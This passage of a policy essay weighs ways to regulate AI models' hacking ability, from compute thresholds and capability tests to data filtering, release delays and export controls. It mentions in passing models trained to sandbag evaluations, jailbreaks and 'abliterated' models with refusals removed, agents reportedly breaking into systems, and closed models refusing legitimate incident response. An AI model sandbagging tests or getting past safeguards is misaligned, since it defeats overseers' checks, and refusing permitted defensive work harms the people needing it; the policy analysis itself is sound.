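*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a trigger in detail, but acknowledges at the start that it is a crude measure. More compute usually lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss usually brings more ability, and more ability usually brings more risk, but each of these links is imperfect. Suppose each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

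Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, while there is still time to protect the weights from theft. A cloud provider can check the amount used without seeing the model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small developers. Ability tests have none of these advantages, so Heim and Koessler would use compute only to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, and let tests decide which safeguards a model needs. In general, they think cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that compute should not decide whether a risky activity may go ahead.

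Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that a fixed compute threshold can sort models reliably. She points out that no law has justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, with 180 billion. The two models differed less in compute than in parameters, however, because Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 took about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters.

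Both sides can be right, because more compute usually means more ability among models built with the same methods at about the same time, but methods improve over several years, so the same ability takes less compute. If language models improved at the rate that Pilz and colleagues found in image recognition, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024 would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a threshold still set at 10²⁵ would no longer cover a model trained with that amount.

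Hooker notes that code models, which are relevant to malware, typically need less compute than general models, so a single compute threshold is more likely to miss them. But she also cites evidence that skill at generating code rises fairly predictably with compute, unlike many other skills. A compute threshold may therefore work better for programming than for most other skills, provided it is set low enough.

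Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures that could include tests for a specific risk. This would give them a predictable workload, but it wouldn't help much with weaker models. A coding model in the top tenth in 2024 might rank in the middle by 2026 and still write malware as well as before. Ranking specialised models only against similar ones, which Hooker also suggests, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

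### Reasoning models and distillation

This debate took place before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Such models weaken the case for compute thresholds in two ways.

One is the counting. Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, because later stages usually added about 1%. By mid-2025, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) reported in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of the total and expected the share to grow. If a developer spends 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and that is 80% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the model crosses the European line only if the later stages count. (The AI Act and California's SB 53 both count them.)

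The other is running time. A reasoning model does better when it has longer to work, and the extra time adds nothing to its training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1 that could beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics but almost certainly fell below California's 10²⁶ threshold. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains that lawmakers can't simply add running time to the total, because the result would depend on how each person used the model. It also notes that a model of GPT-4's standard might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the usual running time.

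Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that improvements made after pre-training can be equivalent to using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Applied in full to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, these improvements would give it the performance of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well over the European threshold of 10²⁵. Heim and Koessler respond that larger models benefit from the same improvements, so the ranking changes little. That is a good answer if the concern is which model is most dangerous, but a weaker one for malware, because an attacker needs a model that can do a particular job, whatever its rank. They also suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about a factor of ten, which would lower the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP and cover the Qwen model.

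*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note by the law firm Fenwick, points out that a distilled model, or "student", can also stay under 10²⁵ FLOP while nearly matching its "teacher". Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers makes little difference. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting teacher models too. If that means the teacher's whole training run, a student of a 10²⁶ FLOP model would cross the European threshold however little it had learned. The paper also recommends excluding open resources. If those include open-weight teachers, many of the low-compute models most relevant here would stay below the threshold.

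There is still a reasonable case for compute thresholds. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments can evaluate models well themselves, and that a duty only to register a model does little harm when it applies to the wrong ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argued that dangerous abilities would probably appear first in the models with the most compute. That is probably still true, but the same abilities reach cheaper models some months later, and a threshold designed to catch the first models with those abilities can miss the later ones.

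### Lowering the line

If models trained with little compute fall below the threshold, the obvious fix is to lower it, an option Heim and Koessler considered. In 2024, a threshold below the frontier meant one between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, the range that includes the Qwen model. Heim and Koessler called this very cautious and the most likely of their options to burden harmless models, but thought it could become justified if society adapted too slowly to what models can do.

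Lowering the compute threshold would add a considerable burden because it would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028 about 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 will exceed 10²⁵, so a threshold ten times lower covers roughly twice as many models. If another tenfold cut doubled the number again, a threshold of 10²⁴ would cover about 330. The actual number would probably be higher, because many more developers can afford a model that costs a million or two to train.

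Puri tested a related idea, that a limit on computing power could stop crime committed with small models without stopping ordinary work. He based his simulated phishing campaign on the 2015 fraud against the American company Ubiquiti, which lost over $46 million, and assumed about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees. He based his disinformation campaign on a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 messages around the Brexit referendum. He measured how much computation a data-centre chip did to generate text, images and speech, varied the assumptions, and raised his upper estimates tenfold to allow for background research and longer reasoning. The campaigns could still run on hardware that anyone can buy.

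Puri then estimated the computing used by five legitimate jobs and reported that each exceeded every campaign. That claim seems too strong. At two operations per parameter per token, his assumptions imply that the disinformation campaign used between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, while his figures for a day of call-centre transcription and a day of screening a company's email are no more than 10¹⁵. However, training a recommendation engine took at least 10¹⁸ operations, and predicting 559 protein structures took 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸. His practical conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also stop some ordinary research and business.

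But these figures measure the compute needed to run models. Even the highest estimate for the disinformation campaign is about 17 million times smaller than the European threshold, which applies to training compute. A law could lower its training threshold to 10²⁴ without affecting anyone who predicts protein structures with an existing model.

Puri's simulations left out malware writing, but the computation it requires is easy to estimate in a similar way. If an attacker asked a 32-billion-parameter model for 1,000 versions of a 2,000-token program, the model would perform about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than the disinformation campaign might need. Computing power would not limit the attacker, but whether any of the programs worked would depend on the model's ability.

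### Tested capability

A capability trigger directly measures what a model can do, and a duty applies if the model scores above a limit on a set of tasks. It can catch a model of any size, including a distilled one, but it misses any model that nobody tests or that is tested badly. Running the tests is fairly cheap. At AISI's prices, ten runs of its long simulated attack cost about $460 with GLM-5.2. It costs far more to fine-tune a model to find its worst case and pay experts to judge the results.

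Ball and Ramakrishnan object that basing duties on test results would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid looking for dangerous abilities. If a bad result brings expensive duties and an untested model brings none, a company saves money by not testing. Puri warned that a developer required to test can also cheat by building a model that does badly on purpose.

They also argue that researchers don't yet agree on which properties are dangerous or how to measure them. This is clearly true of their main example, a model's tendency to deceive its developer. It is less true of hacking, because people can run a program and see whether it works, though they may disagree about how much help is too much.

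Testing models one at a time can still miss a danger that comes from combining them. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a highly capable agent that lacks some dangerous knowledge working with a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a test alone. They also ask whether dozens of small models working in parallel are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train. This question already matters in practice, because ARTEX, the software behind the Vapor Panda attacks, divided its work among several agents in this way.

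### Capability after safeguards

A trigger can allow for refusals by multiplying a model's success rate by the share of harmful requests that get past its safeguards:

net capability = success rate × share of requests that get through

Suppose a duty applies when net capability exceeds 10%. A closed model that succeeds at 60% of attack tasks, with safeguards that let 5% of requests through, has a net capability of 3% and is exempt. If someone then publishes a method that gets half of all requests through, the figure rises to 30%, although the model hasn't changed. Because new methods can change the result, people must be paid to keep attacking the safeguards, which makes this trigger one of the most expensive to run. A developer could also game it by training the model to refuse the kinds of request testers are known to use.

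For an open-weight model, the cautious assumption is that safeguards block nothing, so net capability equals raw capability. Hooker criticises compute thresholds for treating a model with safety training the same as one without it, and says the trained model presents a far lower risk. That is a fair criticism for hosted models, but safety training should count for little in an open-weight model because anyone can reverse it.

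This trigger would cover weaker open-weight models that would be exempt under a test of raw ability designed for closed models. It would also make releasing open weights more burdensome, and some of that burden would fall on security teams that rely on models that don't refuse their requests.

The idea is also circular. If good safeguards keep a model under the threshold, the developer has no duty to maintain them and could weaken them the next day. Lawmakers could make the exemption conditional on keeping the safeguards in place, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers a simpler solution. Under it, the company judges whether a model has crossed the threshold by what the model can do with refusals largely removed, and considers safeguards when deciding what it must do in response.

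### The developer's size

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. In their sample text, a developer has duties if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The idea comes from finance, where a bank's products change so quickly that American regulators often supervise the bank as a whole. Drug regulators approve products one by one, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI development is more like banking.

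A spending trigger is easy to apply because accountants already track spending. It avoids arguments about whether a fine-tuned copy is a new model, and it can cover dangers unrelated to a model's properties, such as a spy stealing a training method. It also covers every model a large company makes, so OpenAI would have had duties for o1-mini, which a compute threshold probably didn't cover.

A company might try to avoid the duty by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators have long treated companies under common control as one. They add that so few firms work at the frontier that such a trick would be obvious.

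The more serious weakness is that a small firm can publish a capable model. At the rough prices used earlier, training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs $14 million in computing. A firm could train five and publish their weights for $70 million, far less than $1 billion. At $2 an hour, the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3's main training run would have cost about $5 million. Research, failed experiments and staff would add to these figures, perhaps many times over. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comments on a California policy report, attributes the distinctive problems of these models to the models themselves, "not their creators (who vary considerably)".

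Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that models well behind the frontier might one day help many people cause serious harm, and say of regulating them, "we do not have any very good answer". Separate rules for the firms that make such models might work if there were only a few, but Ball and Ramakrishnan don't expect the number of firms to stay small. They would put much of the effort into making infrastructure harder to attack, and they worry that strict controls on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

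They also describe a hybrid, in which a company that trains even one model above a compute threshold takes on duties for all its activities. This would cover frontier developers' models below the threshold, which current laws mostly leave out, but not a specialist company that trains only such models.

### Reach

Laws in other fields often base duties on the number of users. Heim and Koessler give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. For AI, they see some merit in combining compute with user numbers, so that a rule covers the most widely used models as well as the most capable.

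A company that hosts its own model can easily count its customers, but for an open-weight model, download counts are a poor substitute. One hosting company may download a model once and serve it to a million people, while automated systems may download it thousands of times without serving any particular user. Anyone can also upload a copy under another name, so a developer could stay under a limit by spreading a model's downloads over several versions.

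A download threshold also takes effect too late. One of Puri's cases is DeepNude, a small image model from 2019 that turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. People downloaded it over 95,000 times in the first week, and copies appeared on other sites after the original page closed. A trigger at 100,000 downloads would have taken effect about when it could no longer achieve anything.

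Total users are the wrong measure for malware. If one in 100,000 users of a popular chatbot is a criminal, ten million users include 100 criminals. A modified model advertised on a criminal forum might have 500 buyers, nearly all of them criminals, but that is too few to meet any reach threshold.

### Four models and five triggers

The table applies one version of each trigger to four models discussed earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, represents the small closed chatbots. "Unknown" means that the public evidence considered so far doesn't establish the figure, though the developer or a regulator may have it.

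| Trigger | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | gpt-oss-20b | GLM-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute over 10²⁵ FLOP | No, about 4.6 × 10²⁴ | Almost certainly not; exact figure unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Hacking ability at OpenAI's High level | Unknown | Probably not; gpt-oss fell short even after hostile fine-tuning | Possibly; it matched a model that OpenAI treated as High on short tasks | Unknown |
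| The same, after safeguards | Unknown, but safeguards are removable | Probably not | Possibly; it refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks | Unknown, but no higher than its raw ability |
| Developer's revenue over $500 million | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Over 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The entry for gpt-oss-20b's compute follows from the model's size. Even if the model used all of its roughly 20 billion parameters on every token, OpenAI would have needed to train it on about 83 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

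GLM-5.2 has the strongest evidence of hacking ability, and only the two capability triggers give a reason to examine it. Only Z.ai or a regulator could supply figures for the model's training compute and the company's revenue. The revenue test catches the other three models for reasons unrelated to their abilities. Alibaba would have duties for a 32-billion-parameter coding model because it runs a very large shopping business. Ball and Ramakrishnan's version counts only spending on AI, which avoids that oddity, but outsiders would find the figure harder to obtain.

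The capability rows use a High threshold because the available evidence is about that level. A lower threshold, such as the ability to write a working password stealer, might cover all four models or none of them. PromptLock showed that gpt-oss-20b could write working attack scripts inside a program that experts had designed, which falls somewhere between those possibilities.

### A cheap screen followed by tests

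Heim and Koessler's proposal combines two triggers. Developers must test models above a compute threshold, and the test results determine what else they must do. This removes much of the perverse incentive that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, because a developer can't avoid a bad result by declining to test a model above the threshold, though it still can with a model below it.

An invented example illustrates the errors that arise under three ways of choosing which models get a full evaluation. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, and 40 of them would give beginners substantial help with malware. A full evaluation correctly flags 90% of such models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. A high compute threshold sends 60 models for full evaluation, including 10 of the 40. A lower threshold sends 300, including 30 of the 40. The third option replaces the compute threshold with a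 short automated hacking test for every model, which correctly flags 75% of the 40 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| Screen | Models fully evaluated | Helpful models caught, out of 40 | Harmless models flagged at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compute line | 60 | 9 | 5 |
| Lower compute line | 300 | 27 | 27 |
| Automated hacking test | 126 | 27 | About 10 |

With the high line, 30 of the 31 missed models are never evaluated, so a perfect evaluation would raise the number caught only from 9 to 10. Much of the research effort goes into better tests, but these would catch almost no additional models below the frontier until the screen changes.

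The automated test catches as many models as the lower compute line but requires fewer than half as many full evaluations. At $500 a model, screening all 1,000 models would cost $500,000 in computing, about a third of the cost of training one model with 10²⁴ FLOP. A regulator could require the test for every general-purpose model above a very low compute line, such as the 10²³ FLOP in the Commission's guidelines. This would follow Heim and Koessler's rule, because a short test is a light duty that a crude measure such as compute can justify.

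That recommendation goes further than theirs. They wanted a first filter that works before training, which no hacking test can do. This is a serious drawback for a frontier model, whose weights might be dangerous as soon as they exist. A cheap model is usually no more dangerous than models already in circulation, so waiting until just before release is less of a problem.

The example also overstates how well the automated test would work, because it assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A model that its developer had trained to look weak would look weak in both, and a model that nobody had adapted to security work might look harmless in both. Outsiders can partly check for this once the weights are public, as AISI and CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then anyone else can download them too.

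A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would still miss some models. By the 6ND formula, training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, and that model would need no test. Hortea and colleagues found models of that size unreliable, so missing them is tolerable for now, though they expect small models to improve.

A model that passes both stages could still fail later. If the limit had been 40% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software flaws, Qwen 3.5 would have passed on the day of its release and failed after the extra training described in *CyberFactory*. A regulator could repeat the automated test every few months, using the best publicly available tools and modified versions of the model. A failed repeat test could still lead to new safeguards for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it would come after people had downloaded the weights.

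## Choosing what the duty should require and weighing its costs

The effect of a duty depends mainly on whether the developer still controls the model. A developer who publishes weights has to do all the useful work before release. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a new rule can affect only later releases and the companies that host existing copies.

| Duty | Closed chatbot | New open-weight model | Weights already downloaded |
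|---|---|---|---|
| Publish test results | Works, but outsiders need access to check them | Works, and anyone can check them later | Warns defenders; does not restrain attackers |
| Test before release | Works; the developer can also fix problems later | Works only if someone acts on the result in time | Too late to change the release |
| Filter training data | Works, but other safeguards do much of the same job | Stays with the weights, though further training can undo it | No effect |
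| Delay the weights | Not applicable; the developer can limit early access instead | Gives defenders some time | No effect |
| Duties on hosting platforms | Mostly unnecessary, because the developer or a licensed host runs the model | Covers people who rent the model, not those with their own hardware | The same; private copies stay out of reach |
| Bar release | Works, and the government can reverse it | Works if nobody leaks the weights | No effect |

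### Publishing results and testing before release

A developer can publish its test results without changing anything else about a release. Z.ai voluntarily published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym and ExploitBench, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Published scores help defenders know what to prepare for. They also help criminals choose which model to download, but criminals can also work that out by trying a few models.

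Testing before release is more useful because the result can still change the decision. Kimi K3 shows how this can work for an open-weight model. Moonshot offered the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated it while the weights were still private. Eleven days was enough for a preliminary assessment, and a law could require a similar gap before the weights are published for any model that does well on a short automated hacking test. The law would also have to give someone the power to extend the gap if the results were bad.

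The United States has a longer window, but only for the strongest models. Aspen Digital (2026), the technology programme of the Aspen Institute, describes a June executive order under which companies can voluntarily share frontier models with the government up to 30 days before release.

### Why hacking knowledge is harder to remove than biological knowledge

Filtering training data is attractive for open-weight models because it is meant to keep the model from learning the material at all, whereas refusal training is easily reversed. This has worked fairly well in biology. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with text about dangerous biology removed. The models did no worse on unrelated tasks, and they resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. They could still use dangerous information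 if someone supplied it in a prompt.

Dangerous biology is a fairly separate subject, so a model can learn to summarise contracts and write Python without training on text about making a virus more infectious. Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to understand what triggers it and what goes wrong afterwards, which is a large part of what an attacker needs to know. The public history of any big program contains many such repairs, with the faulty code next to the corrected code. A developer who removed all of them from the training data would end up with a model that was worse at programming.

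A model can also practise programming during training by running its code, seeing it fail and trying again, whereas similar trial and error in biology requires a laboratory. So even if the developer removes every article about hacking from the training data, the model may learn some hacking skills from ordinary programming tasks.

Malware is probably harder to filter out of training data than exploits. Ransomware opens files, encrypts them and communicates over a network, and so does a backup program. The main difference is whether the computer's owner agreed to run the software. A filter that removes material on exploits could therefore leave a model almost as good at writing a simple password stealer.

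### What Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba changed

Three Chinese developers tested these ideas in practice in autumn 2026, and Moonshot published the most detail. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the company's new model became steadily better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced the improvement, according to the report, to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes.

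Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the test tasks within three attempts, and the version meant for release solved 81.0%.

The proportion of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the reduction looks small for an attacker who can keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the model would succeed on about 54% of attempts without the removal and 42% with it. Given five attempts instead of three, the weakened model would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the 90.5% solved in three attempts without the removal. Real attempts aren't independent, so extra attempts wouldn't recover all of the lost ability, though they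 would probably recover some.

An attacker could also retrain the model. *CyberFactory* nearly doubled another open-weight model's score on CyberGym by training it further on security work. Nobody has shown that the same method would restore what Moonshot removed, but the 9.5-point loss is small compared with that gain.

Nobody outside Moonshot had verified its figures when The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reported them in October. The company planned to publish the weights by 4 November, so anyone relying on the figures should look for later tests by AISI, CAISI or a university. Outsiders can't repeat the whole comparison unless Moonshot also shares the unfiltered version. But they can measure how much extra training restores the hacking ability, which matters more for an open-weight model.

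Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It judged K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard is weak because it compares an open model with closed ones. By Moonshot's own account, K3.1 Pro is better at hacking than Kimi K3, which was one of the strongest models people could already download.

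Tencent released its Hy4 model on 4 November. *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (Sunil and Baptista) reports that the company kept material on finding and fixing software flaws in the training data but excluded material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk. The company promised to publish the weights later with a report on its safety testing, which would give outsiders more evidence than the company's word.

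Filtering also makes a model less useful to defenders. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* lists reverse engineering (taking a finished program apart to see how it works) among the subjects Tencent filtered out. Security teams use it to work out what malware does.

Alibaba made the simplest change by keeping the full weights of its latest flagship model private. The company can still monitor users and withdraw the model, so this is a stronger measure than either filter. Concern about hacking may not have been the reason, because a company can also earn more when customers have to use a model through its service.

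Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect". That seems about right for exploits, but there is very little evidence that either filter makes a model worse at writing ordinary malware, because Moonshot's test did not cover it and Tencent has not yet published its report.

### Delaying the weights

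Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and had security partners it selected evaluate the model during that time. Ding and Anderson add that the company warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights. Such warnings are the best use of a delay, because the recipients can act on them.

A two-week delay is short, however, compared with the time it takes to resolve flaws. Aspen Digital puts the median time to fully resolve a flaw on the American government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities at 43 days, up from 32. Even after a six-week delay, about half of these flaws would still be unresolved.

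Delaying a model's release also achieves less when the model adds little to what people can already download. Regulators could reasonably reserve delays for models that do clearly better on hacking tests than any existing open-weight model, and use the lighter duties for the rest.

### Duties on hosting platforms

Hosting platforms can be repositories, which let people download weights, or inference hosts, which run models on their own computers and rent out access. Hugging Face is both. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how mistakes by distributors, developers and governments could contribute to a major attack.

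A law could require repositories to remove models that have been altered so they no longer refuse requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under "abliterated", the usual word for such models. Removing them would make them harder for casual users to get, but it would do little to stop skilled users, who can alter a model themselves or find a copy elsewhere. It would also take useful tools away from researchers who study safeguards.

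Duties on inference hosts look more promising. They could require hosts to identify their customers, keep records for a limited time and act on signs of abuse. Many criminals would have to rent a near-frontier open-weight model from a host, so these rules could reach them. However, the rules could weaken the privacy that leads some businesses to choose open-weight models, and attackers can move to a host in a country without such rules. These duties would have almost no effect on small models.

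### Barring release

A government can bar access to a closed model and later reverse the decision. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

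The order responded to a reported method of bypassing the models' safeguards. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic later described trying the same method on less capable commercial models, indirectly questioning how much the order had achieved. If a weaker model gives the same help, people can still get that help after the strongest model is barred.

An order against an open-weight model has to come before publication, although Khawam argues that export controls can still work at "the right chokepoints". The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful models to keep the ability to shut them down. No developer can shut down copies on other people's computers, so the bill would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model it covered.

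### China's draft export ban

China's draft goes into much more detail about which technologies it covers. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published it on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, still treated the text as a draft on 17 November. However, exporters have already had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement.

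According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and evading detection if it meets certain thresholds and could be used against critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need only a licence. The ministries seem to have run into the same difficulty as the developers who filter training data, which is that finding vulnerabilities helps defenders as well as attackers.

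Another entry would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a large model. It applies if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached the compute threshold by 20 October, and that only four since mid-2024 had reached the parameter threshold. Kimi K3 was one of the four, and none came from Z.ai or DeepSeek. The draft could therefore require a licence for GLM-5.3, or for the DeepSeek models that attackers have used, only through the top-ten test. That test is broad because it can count usage as well as performance. ChinaTalk also notes that a developer could keep a model just under 2 trillion parameters by design.

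The exemptions make the draft a weak barrier to open weights:

- Technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release, would fall outside the AI controls.
- Developers who want to open-source a licensed technology could get automatic approval, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that such exports could proceed upon registration.
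- Foreigners could still use a restricted model through an app or a developer's service, or in a lightweight form on their own devices.

The Commerce Ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to its explanation reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A small model or an ageing large one would therefore avoid nearly all the controls except, perhaps, the malware ban. Whether that ban covers a general-purpose model that happens to write malware well will depend on the final thresholds and on how officials treat a model's intended purpose.

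The draft probably explains only part of the developers' changes. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro eight days after the ministries published their proposal, so it must have started filtering the training data before the proposal came out. But the companies may have known what was coming, because the ministry says it consulted major firms beforehand. The government may have motives besides safety. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities as strategic assets.

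### What defenders would lose

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 is the best evidence that restrictions can hurt defenders. After closed models refused to help investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers. Aspen Digital, which reports the switch, advises other organisations to have a capable model that doesn't depend on another company's safety policy ready before an incident.

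Developers of closed models could reply that they can fix the mistaken refusals by approving security teams in advance and giving them a version that refuses less, as OpenAI does for authorised security work. That would help organisations that apply early, but many never expect to need such access. A victim may also have good reasons not to send evidence to an outside company, and in this case one of the companies concerned had built the attacker.

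The incident is a strong argument against barring open weights, but a much weaker one against testing or short delays. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. If a law had delayed it by two weeks, it would have come out on 30 June, before the agents' attack began on 9 July. A six-week delay would have kept it private until 28 July, too late for the investigators.

More than 70 companies made the general case against prohibiting open weights in the July letter. They argued that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders "need access to models with comparable capabilities". They also said that open models let people find and fix more vulnerabilities, but accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

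Anthropic did not sign. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely". Both sides have commercial interests. Several signatories publish open-weight models or sell the computing power to run them, and Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The letter is right that a ban would hurt defenders a lot. But giving both sides the same model doesn't give them the same advantage, because an attacker needs one working flaw, while a defender has to find and fix many, then install the fixes. The letter also argues only against a ban, so someone could accept all of it and still support requiring developers to test their models before publishing them.

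### The burden on small developers and researchers

The burden on a small developer depends on which test the duty requires. At the prices used earlier, training a model with 10²³ FLOP costs about $140,000 in computing. A $500 automated hacking test would add about 0.4% to that. If a full evaluation with outside experts cost $100,000 (an invented figure), it would add 71%, but only 0.7% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a version of Sacks's objection about startups, and it is a good objection if the duty requires every developer to run a full evaluation.

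A public institute could pay for the full evaluations instead. In the earlier example with 1,000 models, the automated test flagged 126 for full evaluation. At $100,000 each, the evaluations would cost $12.6 million a year, which a government could afford. The institute would also have to work quickly, because a small company waiting three months for a result could lose its customers to a competitor.

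Researchers publish thousands of modified versions of existing models, and testing each one would waste a lot of their time. The duty could stay with the original developer unless someone trains a version specifically for security work, in which case it would be reasonable to repeat the automated test. Filtering creates a problem for people who study how models hack, or who teach students to defend networks, because they need models with knowledge of hacking. Developers could give them an unfiltered version after checking who they are, but such checks tend to favour large universities over independent researchers.

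### Spending the lag on defence

Governments could also leave weaker models alone and prepare for their spread. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones and get harder to maintain as more developers build capable models. The paper calls for more effort to avoid harmful uses, defend against them and repair the damage. With malware, that could mean arresting the people who sell it, updating software and keeping backups.

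Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, used the term "adaptation buffer" in 2025 for the time between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and its spread to widely available models. She argued that governments should use this time to prepare, because they can't stop the spread for long. Recent estimates put large open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking.

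Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, shows how much defenders can do in that time. Aspen Digital gives the figures for a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities that the scan found | 23,019 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,587 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software (estimate) | 530 |
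| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 14% of the reported flaws and under 5% of the confirmed ones. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't design fixes fast enough. These figures come from less than two months into the programme, and Anthropic did not publish the underlying data. Even so, they suggest that a better model for finding flaws will help defenders little unless someone also pays people to check and repair those flaws.

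Aspen Digital therefore wants the American government to put more effort into helping defenders and less into restricting models. It suggests that CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency, should publish a catalogue of useful models and tools, with training and worked examples. It warns that such a programme would produce "noise without signal" without people to check the results. Small models could contribute to this effort. In July, Cisco released a family of them that helps verified defenders find vulnerabilities in their code.

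RUSI argues that Britain should clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open-weight models before criminals routinely use these models, so that police have the guidance and contacts they need. Investigators may be able to get records from a hosting company, and a seized laptop may contain both the model and the malware. But police usually arrive after the damage, and they can do little about criminals in uncooperative countries or spies working for a foreign state.

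### Organisations that can't patch in time

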